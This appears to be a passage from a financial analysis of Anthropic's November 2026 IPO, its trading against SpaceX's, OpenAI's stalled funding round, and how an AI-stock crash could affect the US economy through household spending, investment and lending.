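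Demand for IPOs can also vanish. Nearly 400 companies went public in the United States in 2021, but only 71 did the next year, when investors feared a recession. A company that waits for a slightly better price may therefore be unable to sell at any acceptable price. Some companies accept that risk. The ticket seller StubHub and the payments company Klarna postponed their offerings during the market turmoil of April 2025, and both listed later that year. The Australian data center company Firmus called off its IPO in October 2026.

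These reasons could make a company hurry even if it thought its shares were fairly priced or underpriced. Similarly, a homeowner who expects mortgages to become scarce might sell early without believing that the buyer is paying too much. Baker and Wurgler's theory also requires the seller to believe that buyers are overpaying.

### How much existing holders sold

Existing holders sold 23.6 million of the 980 million shares in the initial sale, or 2.4 percent, according to Anthropic (2026). At $83 each, they received just under $2 billion. The underwriters then bought their extra shares, all from Anthropic, which reduced the holders' part of the offering to 2.1 percent.

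| November 2026 | Shares | Amount before fees |
|---|---|---|
| Sold to the public by Anthropic | 1,103 million | $91.6 billion |
| Sold to the public by existing holders | 24 million | $2.0 billion |
| Sold privately by Anthropic to seven suppliers and partners | 313 million | $26.0 billion |

Anthropic received $117.6 billion of the $119.5 billion that buyers paid. The private buyers were AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC, and they received non-voting shares.

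Holders sold about one in 750 of the company's shares in the offering, counting options and convertible notes. If they had thought $83 was far too much, they would have had a reason to sell more, but they also had other chances to sell. The lock-up released up to 315 million shares on the first day of trading, 13 times as many as holders sold in the offering, and Anthropic's figures do not include any sales of those shares. Nolan reports that Anthropic has more than 400 backers, including nearly every major venture capital firm. Venture funds eventually have to return money to their own investors, so many will sell whatever they think of the price.

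Sales by the co-founders and senior managers would be more informative, because they know the business best and have no fund to wind up. Even those sales would need careful interpretation, since someone whose whole fortune is in one company has good reason to sell some shares at a fair price.

### OpenAI's unfinished private round

OpenAI tried to raise money without listing. In September it sought $30 billion. In October it cut the valuation from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion, and then the target to about $20 billion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back*). Some investors had reduced their commitments as AI shares fell. The largest backers were likely to come from the United Arab Emirates, including the state-backed fund MGX, and the deal would give OpenAI an option to lease new computing capacity in the region.

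OpenAI wanted to finish its funding round before Anthropic listed, because the two companies draw on similar investors, but it failed to do so. By the start of December it had secured about $11 billion and extended the deadline, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk*, which summarizes another Financial Times report. A financial adviser told the newspaper that not one wealthy client was interested and that there had been "lots of arm twisting" of existing investors.

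Landymore quotes an investor in both companies as saying, "The biggest loser from Anthropic's IPO is OpenAI." Anthropic's sale may well have taken money that would otherwise have gone to OpenAI. But OpenAI had cut both its valuation and its target about three weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading, so the listing cannot have caused all of OpenAI's difficulties unless investors were already setting money aside for it.

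OpenAI had enough cash to wait to list. Forlini reports, from an unnamed source, that it had $130 billion on its balance sheet, nearly three times the cash it expected to use in 2026. But its costs were growing, and private investors had become much less willing to fund them.

### Which explanation fits each company

Anthropic's need for capital is a better explanation for its decision to list than for its choice of November. Nearly all the money raised went to the company, which has very large bills ahead. But at the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash and available credit, enough to cover the roughly $95 billion shortfall calculated earlier for a year without growth, even if it had sold no shares.

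It is also not clear that Anthropic had outgrown private investors. OpenAI raised $122 billion from them in March, slightly more than Anthropic received in November from its public and private sales combined. By the fall, however, OpenAI was struggling to raise a sixth of that amount, which gave Anthropic reason to fear that it would have trouble raising private money too.

The best explanation for the November date is that Anthropic wanted to raise a large cash reserve while it could still find buyers, which is a mild form of market timing. There is much less evidence that its managers thought the shares were overpriced. They went ahead after the expected price had fallen by more than a quarter, existing holders sold very little in the offering, and the company priced the shares below what buyers paid on the first day. The main evidence that managers did think the shares were overpriced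 is that the company sold more of them at the higher price.

The need for money does less to explain OpenAI's choice, because it had larger losses and commitments than Anthropic and still waited. Timing better explains its behavior in June, when Altman wanted a higher price and advisers feared a volatile market. Private money allowed OpenAI to keep waiting in September, even though it was by then seeking a valuation far above $1 trillion. Its refusal to list at that point suggests that it also wanted to avoid public scrutiny of its accounts.

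The shortage of private money could now give OpenAI a reason to list instead of waiting. It expects to list in the first half of 2027. If it lists at a valuation below the $1.25 trillion it sought from private investors, the more likely reason will be that it needs the money. If it postpones again while it still has plenty of cash, it is probably waiting for a better price or better results to publish.

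## What the first months of trading show

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's shares were about 45 percent above their $83 offer price, and SpaceX's were about 2 percent below their $135 offer price. Both had swung much further since listing. People who called either listing a triumph or a disaster were usually right at the time but often wrong a week or two later.

### SpaceX from June to December

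SpaceX's shares passed $225 within days of listing but had lost most of that gain by June 23, when they touched $147.11 at the opening (Combs, 2026, *Elon Musk's SpaceX erases gains since red-hot debut on US stock market*). They first fell below the offer price on July 15. *SpaceX shares slide below IPO price* (The Straits Times, 2026) attributes that slide to profit-taking, doubts about the valuation and SpaceX's sale of $25 billion of bonds.

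SpaceX shares hit their low in early August, around the first lock-up release. Two months later they were back at $171.92, according to Lincoln (2026), in *SpaceX (NASDAQ:SPCX) Stock Price Down 2.5%*. They then fell 9.1 percent on October 22, according to Garza (2026), in *SpaceX (NASDAQ:SPCX) Shares Down 9.1%*. By late November they were below the offer price again, as EconoTimes' *SpaceX Class A Shares Decline 12.25% Over 30 Days to Nov. 27* (2026) shows. The December 4 figure below is calculated from a percentage change in EconoTimes' *SPCX Pares Premarket Gain to 1.51% After Reaching $137.17* (2026).

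| Date | SpaceX share price | Compared with the offer price |
|---|---|---|
| June 12, close | about $161 | +19% |
| Mid-June, high | above $225 | +67% |
| June 23, low at the opening | $147.11 | +9% |
| July 15 | $134 | –1% |
| August 6, opening | about $107 | –21% |
| October 6, close | $171.92 | +27% |
| October 22 | $144.75 | +7% |
| November 27, before the opening | $127.44 | –6% |
| December 4, close | about $132 | –2% |

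An investor who bought in the offering had a small loss in December. One who bought at $225 was down more than half by August and still down about 41 percent in December.

### Anthropic's first two weeks

Anthropic's shares moved almost as far in two weeks as SpaceX's had in six months. They reached a high of $115.10 on the first day, then fell for the next three days and closed below the offer price on November 24. EconoTimes' *Cramer Says Nvidia Gain, Anthropic Rebound Challenge AI Spending Doubts* (2026) gives the closing prices for that week. The November 30 close comes from a summary of press reports, AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). The December high comes from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026).

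| Date | Anthropic share price | Compared with the offer price |
|---|---|---|
| November 19, opening | $111.50 | +34% |
| November 19, close | $97.17 | +17% |
| November 24, close | $81.91 | –1% |
| Week of November 23, low | $73.85 | –11% |
| November 27, close | $91.88 | +11% |
| November 30, close | $106.45 | +28% |
| December 3, high | $123.18 | +48% |
| December 4 | about $120 | +45% |

The company had about 18 billion shares, counting options and convertible notes, so it was worth roughly $1.3 trillion at the low and $2.2 trillion at the high. Anthropic published no financial results between those two dates. A buyer at the opening trade was down 34 percent at the low and up about 8 percent on December 4. Someone who received shares at $83 was never down more than 11 percent.

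*Anthropic is now AI's bellwether* (Garfinkle, 2026) gives the company's value at the first close as $1.27 trillion or $1.76 trillion, depending on how shares are counted. The lower figure implies about 13 billion shares, roughly the number already issued, and the higher figure implies about 18 billion.

### The fall in AI shares during the autumn

Anthropic listed in a falling market, two weeks after the Nasdaq-100 fell 6.4 percent on November 5. *Anthropic Is Going Public Into a Shaky Market* (Thoelcke, 2026) reports that in the month to November 17, a fund tracking the Nasdaq-100 lost 7.5 percent and a widely held fund of chipmakers lost 14 percent.

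Nvidia's troubles made this worse. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned during a scandal the week before Anthropic's listing. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO*, expected the scandal to bring closer scrutiny of chip exports. The board reinstated Huang on November 23, and Nvidia's shares jumped 31.5 percent in a day. EconoTimes still reported them down 26 percent for the month, which suggests they had lost around 40 percent before the jump. Nvidia's quarterly revenue had doubled in a year, so weak current demand for its chips is unlikely to explain the fall.

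CoreWeave fell further over a longer period. It listed in March 2025 at about $40 a share, and its shares later reached $187. On November 23 they rose 21 percent to $47.90, according to *Anthropic Fizzles While the Market Sizzles* (Moadel, 2026), so they had fallen back to just under $40 before that.

### What moved the sector and what moved Anthropic

A simple way to separate the two is to compare Anthropic's shares with the Nasdaq-100 on the same day. On November 20, its second day of trading, Anthropic fell about 8 percent. The index fell 4.6 percent, according to market data on 24/7 Wall St.'s *Will Rhind on the Anthropic IPO* (2026). A new and volatile share usually moves more than the index, so the sector could account for most or all of Anthropic's loss.

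On November 23, the index rose 5.8 percent on the news about Huang, and Oracle gained 12 percent, but Anthropic was down 4 percent in the afternoon. Over the two days together, the index gained about 1 percent and Anthropic lost 12 percent, so the index's moves don't explain Anthropic's loss.

Moadel explains that Oracle and CoreWeave sell the computing capacity that Anthropic rents, so confidence in Nvidia helps them more directly than it helps Anthropic. This accounts for their gains but not Anthropic's loss. Moadel also points to the coming lock-up releases and public shareholders' lack of control, but investors knew about both before trading began. Some investors may have sold Anthropic to buy Nvidia while it was cheap, although no published trading data confirms it.

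The rebound was also specific to Anthropic. Its shares rose about 30 percent between November 23 and December 2, while the Nasdaq-100 rose 2 or 3 percent. On the morning of December 2, Anthropic was up 5.7 percent from its opening price and Nvidia was down 1.4 percent, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic Surges 5.7% Intraday, Outpacing Its Own Supply Chain* (2026).

The rise could have several causes. AiSeek cites a New York Post report that investors expected Anthropic to announce a breakthrough against a powerful form of encryption. Anthropic's chief executive had also proposed federal rules for AI, though EconoTimes cautioned that the timing did not prove a connection between the proposal and the rise. Investors may also have expected index funds to buy shares. None of this changed the sales or costs Anthropic had reported.

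The most useful comparison is from December 4. After the report that OpenAI's revenue had stopped growing, Nvidia fell 8 percent and CoreWeave 12 percent, while Anthropic was roughly flat, according to Forlini. Investors who thought demand for AI was weakening everywhere should have sold Anthropic too, so the pattern fits the view that OpenAI was losing customers to competitors. But this is only one day, and Huang's appearance before a Senate committee the day before was also pushing down Nvidia's shares.

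### How the verdicts fared

On November 19, Tangermann wrote that Anthropic's stock "sputters," because it had closed well below its opening trade. On November 23, Moadel asked whether it was headed for $75 "or even $50." Others were hopeful after the shares recovered. Television commentator Jim Cramer said after the close on November 27 that short-term sellers were giving way to long-term holders, and that the rebound challenged doubts about AI spending. On November 30, Ives forecast that the shares would reach $120 by the end of the year.

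In June, Duprey (2026) had similarly argued in *The Biggest IPO in History Is Unraveling* that SpaceX's shares would fall further.

| Verdict | Price at the time | Price afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Duprey, June 23: SpaceX has further to fall | about $147 at the opening | $134 on July 15, $171.92 on October 6 |
| Tangermann, November 19: Anthropic sputters | about $97 | $82.79 on November 25 |
| Moadel, November 23: $75 or even $50? | $85.58 | $106.45 on November 30 |
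| Cramer, November 27: long-term holders are taking over | $91.88 | about $120 on December 4 |
| Ives, November 30: $120 by the end of the year | $106.45 | above $120 on December 3 |

Tangermann's verdict looked good for a week but poor after two. Moadel's first figure proved right within days, when the shares touched $73.85, but a reader who sold because of it would have missed the gain of more than 60 percent that followed. Duprey was right for six weeks. Ives was right within three days, which is too soon to confirm an argument about many years of growth. It is also too soon to judge Wedbush's $120 target, set on November 23.

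Anthropic's listing does not fit the description of a "rug pull," the harshest charge made against it, which Terrats reports without naming the critic. In a rug pull, a term from cryptocurrency, promoters talk up a new coin, sell their own holdings and leave buyers with something worthless. Existing holders supplied only about 2 percent of the shares in Anthropic's public offering, and most of the money went to a company with real customers. Terrats rejects the charge partly because the shares looked better after the second week than after the first. That is a weak defense, because a fall in the third week would not make the listing a rug pull either.

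Several commentators called Anthropic a bellwether, a share whose movements show where the rest of the market is heading. Joe Fath, a partner at the venture capital firm Eclipse, told Garfinkle it was important for the whole "AI trade" that the shares did well. Cramer went further and said Anthropic had replaced Nvidia as the bellwether. The argument, as Scott (2026) explains it in *Anthropic (NASDAQ*, is that Nvidia's shares track how much companies are willing to build, while Anthropic's track whether customers will pay for what those companies build.

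So far Anthropic's shares have been a poor bellwether. They fell on November 23, the sector's best day, and held steady on December 4, when suppliers' shares dropped. Cramer could answer that the two companies' share prices measure different things and should diverge. In that case, Anthropic's quarterly revenue would be a far better measure of what customers pay than its share price, which moved by two thirds without any new revenue figure.

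### What a first-day jump measures

The 17 percent gain on the first day shows how far Anthropic and its banks set the offer price below what buyers would pay that afternoon. Economists call this underpricing. The cost to the seller is the gap multiplied by the number of shares sold. For the 1.127 billion shares in the public offering:

($97.17 – $83) × 1.127 billion = $16.0 billion

Adding the 313 million shares that Anthropic sold privately at the same price brings the total to $20.4 billion, close to Jay Ritter's estimate of $20 billion. The result depends heavily on which day's closing price is used. Measured by the November 24 close, the offering was slightly overpriced, but by the December 3 close of $121.04, the gap on the public shares alone was about $43 billion. Researchers use the first day because other news has had less time to affect the price.

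A first-day gain of 17 percent is close to the average of about 19 percent in Ritter's records of American IPOs since 1980, so underpricing on this scale is not by itself a sign of a bubble. In 1999 and 2000, the average was around 65 percent.

Why companies accept this cost is an old puzzle. Kevin Rock, an economist, proposed one answer in 1986. Suppose that half of all new shares are worth $12 and half are worth $8, and that all of them sell for $10. Well-informed investors order only the good ones. Ordinary investors cannot tell the difference, so they order everything, and receive half of what they want in the good offerings but all of it in the bad ones. For each share they order, their average result is:

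(½ × ½ × $2) – (½ × $2) = –$0.50

Ordinary investors would soon stop buying. The average share is worth $10, but these investors break even only at about $9.33, so companies have to lower the price to that level to keep them. The average first-day gain is then about 7 percent.

Anthropic's sale showed this kind of rationing. *Anthropic’s IPO is a bellwether—and a warning* (Brady, 2026) reports that about 1,200 institutions placed orders at $83 and more than half received nothing, while individuals got about 15 percent of the offering. Banks also benefit from a low price because it pleases the investment funds that are their regular clients and reduces the risk of unsold shares. None of these explanations establishes whether Anthropic was worth $1.5 trillion.

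### How a small float magnifies swings

The initial sale covered 980 million of roughly 18 billion shares, or about 5 percent. The underwriters' extra shares and those that the lock-up released on the first day raised the figure to about 8 percent. Owners of the rest could not sell, even if they thought the price was far too high.

At the offer price, another $10 billion from investors would buy 12 percent of the shares in Anthropic's initial sale but less than 1 percent of the whole company. The price would have to rise until enough of the few available holders agreed to sell, and the new price would then apply to all 18 billion shares. The same thing happens in reverse when a few holders want to sell. Trading was also heavy on the first day. About 312 million shares had changed hands by 12:17 p.m., according to Google Finance's *Anthropic PBC (ANT) Stock Price & News*. That equals almost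 a third of the initial sale, though some shares were probably traded more than once.

A small float can also keep a price too high. Investors who expect a fall usually borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back for less, but a small float leaves few shares to borrow. Edward Miller, a finance professor, argued in 1977 that prices in such conditions reflect the opinions of the most optimistic buyers. Anthropic's fall below $83 shows that pessimism could still lower the price, at least when buyers of the new shares changed their minds and sold.

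Some investment funds add to the swings. GraniteShares launched one fund that aims for twice Anthropic's daily gain or loss and another that aims for twice the opposite. Take two such funds with $100 million each, and suppose the shares rise 10 percent:

| | Fund betting on a rise | Fund betting on a fall |
|---|---|---|
| Position at the start | $200 million | –$200 million |
| Position after the rise | $220 million | –$220 million |
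| Fund's own money after the rise | $120 million | $80 million |
| Position it now needs | $240 million | –$160 million |
| Shares it has to buy | $20 million | $60 million |

Both funds buy after a rise and sell after a fall, which pushes the price further in the same direction. How much this mattered in November depends on the funds' size. Will Rhind, who runs GraniteShares, predicted that Anthropic's shares would follow SpaceX's, jumping at first and then reversing violently. The first week matched his prediction, but he also earns money from traders who expect such swings.

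These conditions limit what can be learned from the share price. It does show how much it would cost Anthropic to raise more money on a given day, and its reaction to a specific piece of news can be informative. But the low of $73.85 and the high of $123.18 are both well within the range between Khan's low and high cases, $25 and $188 a share, so neither contradicts any of the main views of the company. Pástor and Veronesi's theory predicts large swings when investors are very unsure about growth, but critics would also expect them from speculation.

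### The long-run record of new listings

In Ritter's data on past IPOs, investors who bought at the first-day close and held for three years ended up, on average, roughly 20 percentage points behind the broad market. Small companies accounted for most of the gap. Those with inflation-adjusted yearly sales below $100 million trailed by about 30 points, while those with higher sales trailed by less than 10.

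Anthropic and SpaceX belong in the second group, so the average is a poor argument against them. But the data is of little use for judging companies this large. Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was more than 300 times the $100 million threshold, and hardly any earlier company had listed at a comparable value.

The record of the biggest offerings looks worse. Terrats cites a count of 11 out of 15 trading below their offer price after a year. The companies' share prices support that count if the ranking uses the money first raised and excludes offerings less than a year old. The 11 were Alibaba, Facebook, General Motors, Rivian, Uber, Coupang, Lineage, Didi, Blackstone, HCA and Kenvue, while Visa, Arm, Airbnb and Snap were above their offer price.

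The count is weaker evidence than it seems. If each share had an even chance of being up or down, at least 11 of the 15 would be down about 6 percent of the time. The results were also not independent, since Blackstone listed just before the financial crisis, and Rivian, Coupang and Didi all listed in 2021, before technology shares slumped. Alibaba was only a few percent below its offer price, and Snap was only slightly above. Because Arm and Airbnb more than doubled, equal investments in all 15 would have roughly broken even, though the market as a whole did better in most of those years.

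A different anniversary would also change the result, as three of these companies show. The later prices are approximate.

| | Offer price | First close | After one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visa (March 2008) | $44 | $56.50 | $54 | $70 |
| Facebook (May 2012) | $38 | $38.23 | $26 | $81 |
| Alibaba (September 2014) | $68 | $93.89 | $66 | $178 |

After one year, Facebook looked like a failure and Alibaba a disappointment. After three years, both had more than doubled. Visa's modest first-year gain was impressive because the S&P 500 had fallen about 40 percent. Thoelcke uses the same three companies to argue that a troubled market at listing predicts little, since Visa and Facebook later did well and Alibaba, which listed in calm conditions, stalled. That argument is fair over a long enough period. Alibaba's shares passed $300 in 2020, but in October 2022, eight years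 after the listing, they were below $68 again.

Cisco, which made much of the equipment behind the early internet, shows how long it can take to justify a high price. Brady notes that its yearly revenue has tripled since 2000 but that the company is worth a third less than at its peak in March 2000. Its share price has done better than its total value because Cisco has bought back many of its shares, but the price still did not regain its 2000 peak until December 2025.

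## What a fall in AI shares would do to the wider economy

A fall in AI shares could cause a recession even if they had been reasonably priced, and if they were overpriced, investors could lose trillions of dollars while most workers kept their jobs. Gensler told CNN the only uncertainty was whether Americans faced "a soft recession or something more dramatic." Wilkins reports that in the same week Kristalina Georgieva, head of the International Monetary Fund, described the world economy as "standing on one leg, on the AI leg." Furman and several other economists expect much less damage.

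A fall could hurt people who own no AI shares because shareholders would spend less, companies would stop building data centers, and lenders would lose money on the ones already built.

### Spending by households that own shares

Households tend to spend more when their shares rise and less when they fall, which economists call the wealth effect. *Stock Market Wealth and the Real Economy* (Chodorow-Reich, Nenov and Simsek, 2021) estimates it at 3.2 cents of yearly spending per dollar of stock wealth. The paper compares parts of the United States where residents owned a lot of shares with parts where they owned few. When the market rose, employment and pay grew more in the areas with more stock wealth, but only at businesses that sell locally, such as restaurants. A general improvement in the economy would have helped factories too, so the pattern suggests that shareholders' spending created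 the jobs.

In *An AI Boom Reversal* (Econbrowser, 2026), the economist Menzie Chinn uses an estimate of 2.7 cents from Bigot and Espic of the Banque de France, who attribute about half of the growth in American consumption in 2025 to rising share prices. Furman thinks the effect has been only about 1 cent since the pandemic, according to Baker's *Mysteries of the AI Bubble* (2026).

AI-related companies were worth well over $25 trillion in early November and the whole American stock market about $80 trillion, by the figures of Baker (2026), in *After the AI Bubble Crashes*. Suppose AI shares fell 40 percent and all other shares kept their value:

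40% × $25 trillion = $10 trillion of lost wealth

$10 trillion × 0.032 = $320 billion less spending a year

That is about 1 percent of US GDP (roughly $33 trillion). The table also shows Baker's example, in which the whole market falls 30 percent.

| | Wealth lost | Lost spending at 1 cent | At 2.7 cents | At 3.2 cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI shares fall 40%, others hold | $10 trillion | 0.3% of GDP | 0.8% | 1.0% |
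| All shares fall 30% | $24 trillion | 0.7% of GDP | 2.0% | 2.3% |

These figures describe a single drop to a lower level of spending, not losses that grow every year. They are somewhat too high because foreign investors own nearly a fifth of American shares. The Economist's *How AI setback, high valuations, falling stocks, weak consumer demand could spark* gives a figure of 1.6 percent of GDP for a fall like the dot-com crash, and describes that as enough to cause a recession.

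The effect on spending depends more on whether households cut 1 cent or 3 cents for each dollar of wealth they lose than on which of the two falls in share prices occurs. Furman argues that stock wealth has risen enormously in five years, yet consumption is not an unusually large share of GDP. Baker suggests that households may have spent their gains on homes, which the national accounts treat as investment. If so, a crash would hurt the housing market rather than shops. High interest rates could also have held consumption down, hiding the effect of rising share prices. But the 3.2-cent estimate rests on data from before the pandemic, and household behaviour may have changed since.

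Mitra and Rapach (2026), two economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, found in *Downside Risk to the Stock Market and Consumption* that consumption has become more sensitive to the stock market. This does not necessarily contradict Furman. Households own more shares than they used to, so the same percentage fall costs them more dollars, and total spending can drop further even if each dollar lost reduces it by less.

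The effect would take time to appear, so a few good months after a crash would be little evidence that the economy had escaped harm. Technology shares began to fall in March 2000, but consumption grew at rates of 3.8, 4.0 and 3.6 percent in the next three quarters, according to CEPR's *The Stock Market's Effect on Consumption Is Limited and Slow* (2011).

Some investors expect a small effect because the wealthiest fifth of Americans own the vast majority of stocks and don't change their habits when their wealth moves a little, an argument made in Advisor Perspectives' *The Wealth Effect Is Not Always Virtuous* (2025). But the economy may also depend heavily on spending by the rich. Baker's *Why the Bursting of the AI Bubble Would Be Good* cites a Moody's analysis in which the highest-earning fifth accounted for all the growth in inflation-adjusted spending over a year. If they cut back, other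 people's spending isn't growing fast enough to make up the difference.

### Why a halt to construction would cost less than it seems

Americans were spending about $840 billion a year on data centers and the equipment inside them by the fall of 2026, or 2.5 percent of GDP. Yet Furman (2026) estimates in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* that the boom in this spending has raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent. He used FRB/US, the large economic model the Federal Reserve's staff use for forecasts.

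About half of the $840 billion would have happened anyway if spending had followed its trend from 2015 to 2022. The boom added the other half, about 1.3 percent of GDP, and companies imported roughly three quarters of that. GDP counts only what a country produces itself. If an American company buys $100 of equipment and $75 of it comes from abroad, investment rises by $100, but statisticians subtract the $75 of imports, so GDP rises by $25. For the whole boom:

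1.3% of GDP × 25% = about 0.3% of GDP

The import share is close to 90 percent for computers but only about 10 percent for construction, so American builders and electricians would lose more work in a halt than one would expect from the total. Furman's full simulation also includes the further spending that the first purchases lead to, and the higher interest rates the Federal Reserve sets in response to a stronger economy. When he adds the rise in AI shares, the effect on GDP doubles to about 0.6 percent.

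Furman's earlier work left a very different impression. In September 2025 he calculated that without data centers and information technology, the economy would have grown at a yearly rate of just 0.1 percent in the first half of that year (Lichtenberg, *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1%*, 2025). That calculation took out the investment but not the imports that came with it, so it greatly overstated how much the economy depended on AI. In October 2026, economists at the University of Hawaiʻi reached a conclusion close to Furman's newer one, that without the AI boom the U.S. would be growing more slowly "but not in recession" (University of Hawaiʻi, *U.S. would be growing more slowly without AI boom*, 2026).

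The model works about the same way in reverse. Furman finds that if construction returned to its old trend and AI shares lost their gains, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the next year and a quarter point lower in the year after. Lower interest rates would limit the slowdown. The boom has pushed rates up, which hurts housing and other building. Construction spending outside data centers, power and homes has fallen 13 percent in a year.

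This is probably a low estimate. Furman warns in *What If?* that the model handles the financial system poorly and can understate effects. The Economic Policy Institute's *How AI spending is impacting the U.S. economy* attributes more than a percentage point of growth to AI investment and the stock boom, though it calls the share of imports an open question.

Forecasters also disagree about how far AI investment would fall. Baker (2026), in *The AI Bubble and Government Debt*, puts this investment at 1.6 percent of GDP and expects it to drop nearly to zero. Because three quarters of it is imported, the drop would directly remove only about 0.4 percent of GDP. Ma (2026), in *Stocks will tumble much further as AI investment will slow next year*, reports that Vicky Redwood of the research firm Capital Economics expects a fall of only about 10 percent, in 2028, which might take 0.1 percent off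 GDP. She thinks the large cloud companies will keep replacing old equipment and trying to stay ahead of rivals.

Imports shift the loss from the United States to the countries that make the equipment. Redwood estimates that slower AI investment will cut about 3 percentage points from Taiwan's growth in 2027 and 1 point from South Korea's.

### Losses for lenders, and how 2026 compares with 2000 and 2008

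A company that rents out computing capacity may borrow $80 to build a $100 data center and repay the loan from customers' fees. If the customers leave and the data center sells for $50, the owners lose their $20 and the lenders lose $30. Lenders with large losses often cut back on other loans, so a bakery or a homebuyer with no connection to AI may find it harder to borrow.

Gensler thinks history will show that lenders to the AI industry lent too much too quickly, according to 财联社's *前SEC主席重磅研判：AI确是泡沫* (2026), a Chinese news report on his CNN interview. He expects the giant technology companies to survive but thinks companies like CoreWeave could go bankrupt.

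The crashes of 2000 and 2008 show why debt matters. The S&P 500 lost about half its value in the dot-com crash and slightly more between 2007 and 2009, but unemployment peaked at 6.3 percent after the first crash and at 10 percent after the second. Apart from telecommunications companies, the dot-com businesses had raised most of their money by selling shares, so shareholders took most of the losses. Borrowing paid for the housing boom. Americans' home mortgage debt more than doubled between 2000 and 2007, from under $5 trillion to over $10 trillion, and some investment banks held about $30 of assets for every dollar of their own money, so a 4 percent loss on those assets was enough to make them insolvent.

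AI borrowing is much smaller than the earlier growth in mortgage debt, which was roughly 6 percent of GDP a year for seven years. The Bank of England counted $450 billion of AI borrowing in the first nine months of 2026, a pace of $600 billion a year, or about 1.8 percent of US GDP. If half of the $450 billion went bad and lenders recovered half of that, they would lose about $113 billion. American banks hold only part of the debt and have more than $2 trillion in capital.

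By this measure, AI in 2026 looks more like 2000 than 2008, although the industry's reliance on debt is growing. The $450 billion also leaves out loans from earlier years. *The Fed doesn't know who's financing the $3 trillion AI boom* (Gomes, 2026) warns that the central bank cannot see who would take the losses. Gensler makes a similar complaint about deals that companies keep off their balance sheets. This matters because a moderate loss can do serious damage if it falls on a few heavily indebted lenders.

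### The forecasts side by side

| | What happens to AI | Effect on the US economy |
|---|---|---|
| Furman's simulation | Construction returns to trend and AI shares lose their gains | Growth about half a point lower, then a quarter point |
| Redwood | Investment falls 10% in 2028, S&P 500 falls 17% from its peak | Slower growth, no major downturn |
| Chinn | Shares stay at their early November level | Slower growth, unless markets become disorderly |
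| Baker | All shares fall 30% and AI investment collapses | Almost certainly a recession |
| Krugman (2026), in *After the Bubble Bursts* | The bubble bursts | Almost surely a recession, with a slow recovery |
| Gensler | Investment retreats before November 2028 | A recession like the one after the dot-com crash, milder than 2008 |

Some of these forecasts are compatible because they assume falls of different sizes. But they also differ in how much they assume households cut spending when they lose wealth. Redwood expects lower share prices to reduce GDP by about 0.4 percent. The 17 percent fall she forecasts, in a market worth about $80 trillion, would erase nearly $14 trillion, so her figure implies that households spend about 1 cent less for each dollar lost, the same as Furman's. At Baker's 3 cents, the same fall would reduce GDP by about 1.2 percent.

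The milder forecasts also assume that lenders stay calm. Chinn writes that disorderly markets would create uncertainty, which reduces spending, and concludes "So who knows." Krugman argues from the history of burst bubbles instead of a model. He favors the view that the recession would be worse than the one after the dot-com boom, and expects unemployment to stay high for years even if the recession is short. However, the burst bubbles he draws on include the housing crash, which involved far more debt.

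Ed Yardeni, who runs an investment research firm, doubts that a crash has begun. According to 财联社, he calls the market a self-correcting bubble, in which worry about high prices keeps them from rising too far. China's index of AI and technology shares has recently crashed, falling 40 percent. But Baker notes that the index was worth only $1.2 trillion beforehand, so the loss of about $500 billion is a poor guide to the effects of an American crash twenty or more times as large.

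### Who would bear the losses

Anthropic's listing has so far moved only a small part of the risk to the public. If its shares fell by half from their December 4 price of about $120, the company's value would drop by nearly $1.1 trillion, but the 1.127 billion shares in the public offering would account for only about $68 billion of that, or 6 percent. Founders, employees, venture funds and suppliers such as Amazon would bear most of the rest.

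Many of them would lose only paper gains. Investors in the May round paid the equivalent of about $60 a share, so they would break even. Someone who bought in the offering at $83 would lose 28 percent, and a buyer at $120 would lose half. The public's share of any later loss will grow as lock-ups end and insiders sell.

Index funds would spread the losses to many more people, mostly through older companies. Neither Anthropic nor SpaceX is in the S&P 500, but other AI-related companies make up almost half of it. If those companies' shares fell 40 percent, a saver with $10,000 in an S&P 500 fund would lose nearly $2,000. The saver would also have a small indirect stake in Anthropic, because Amazon and Google own part of it.

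Advisor Perspectives estimates that retirement plans hold at least 40 percent of Americans' shares. A 30-year-old worker can wait for prices to recover, but a retiree who needs the money may have to sell after the fall. Pension funds and insurers that own AI companies' bonds could also lose money.

People who own no shares could still lose their jobs. Baker points out that employment took four years to return to its earlier level after the 2001 recession, even though GDP had barely fallen. He still thinks most Americans would eventually gain from a crash. Because the rich would spend less, the Federal Reserve could lower interest rates and the government could spend more on health care and education without causing inflation. These gains depend on policymakers acting quickly, and Baker concedes that Congress did too little after both 2000 and 2008. Krugman, in *Warning*, doubts that the Federal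 Reserve could prevent a recession if the technology boom collapsed.
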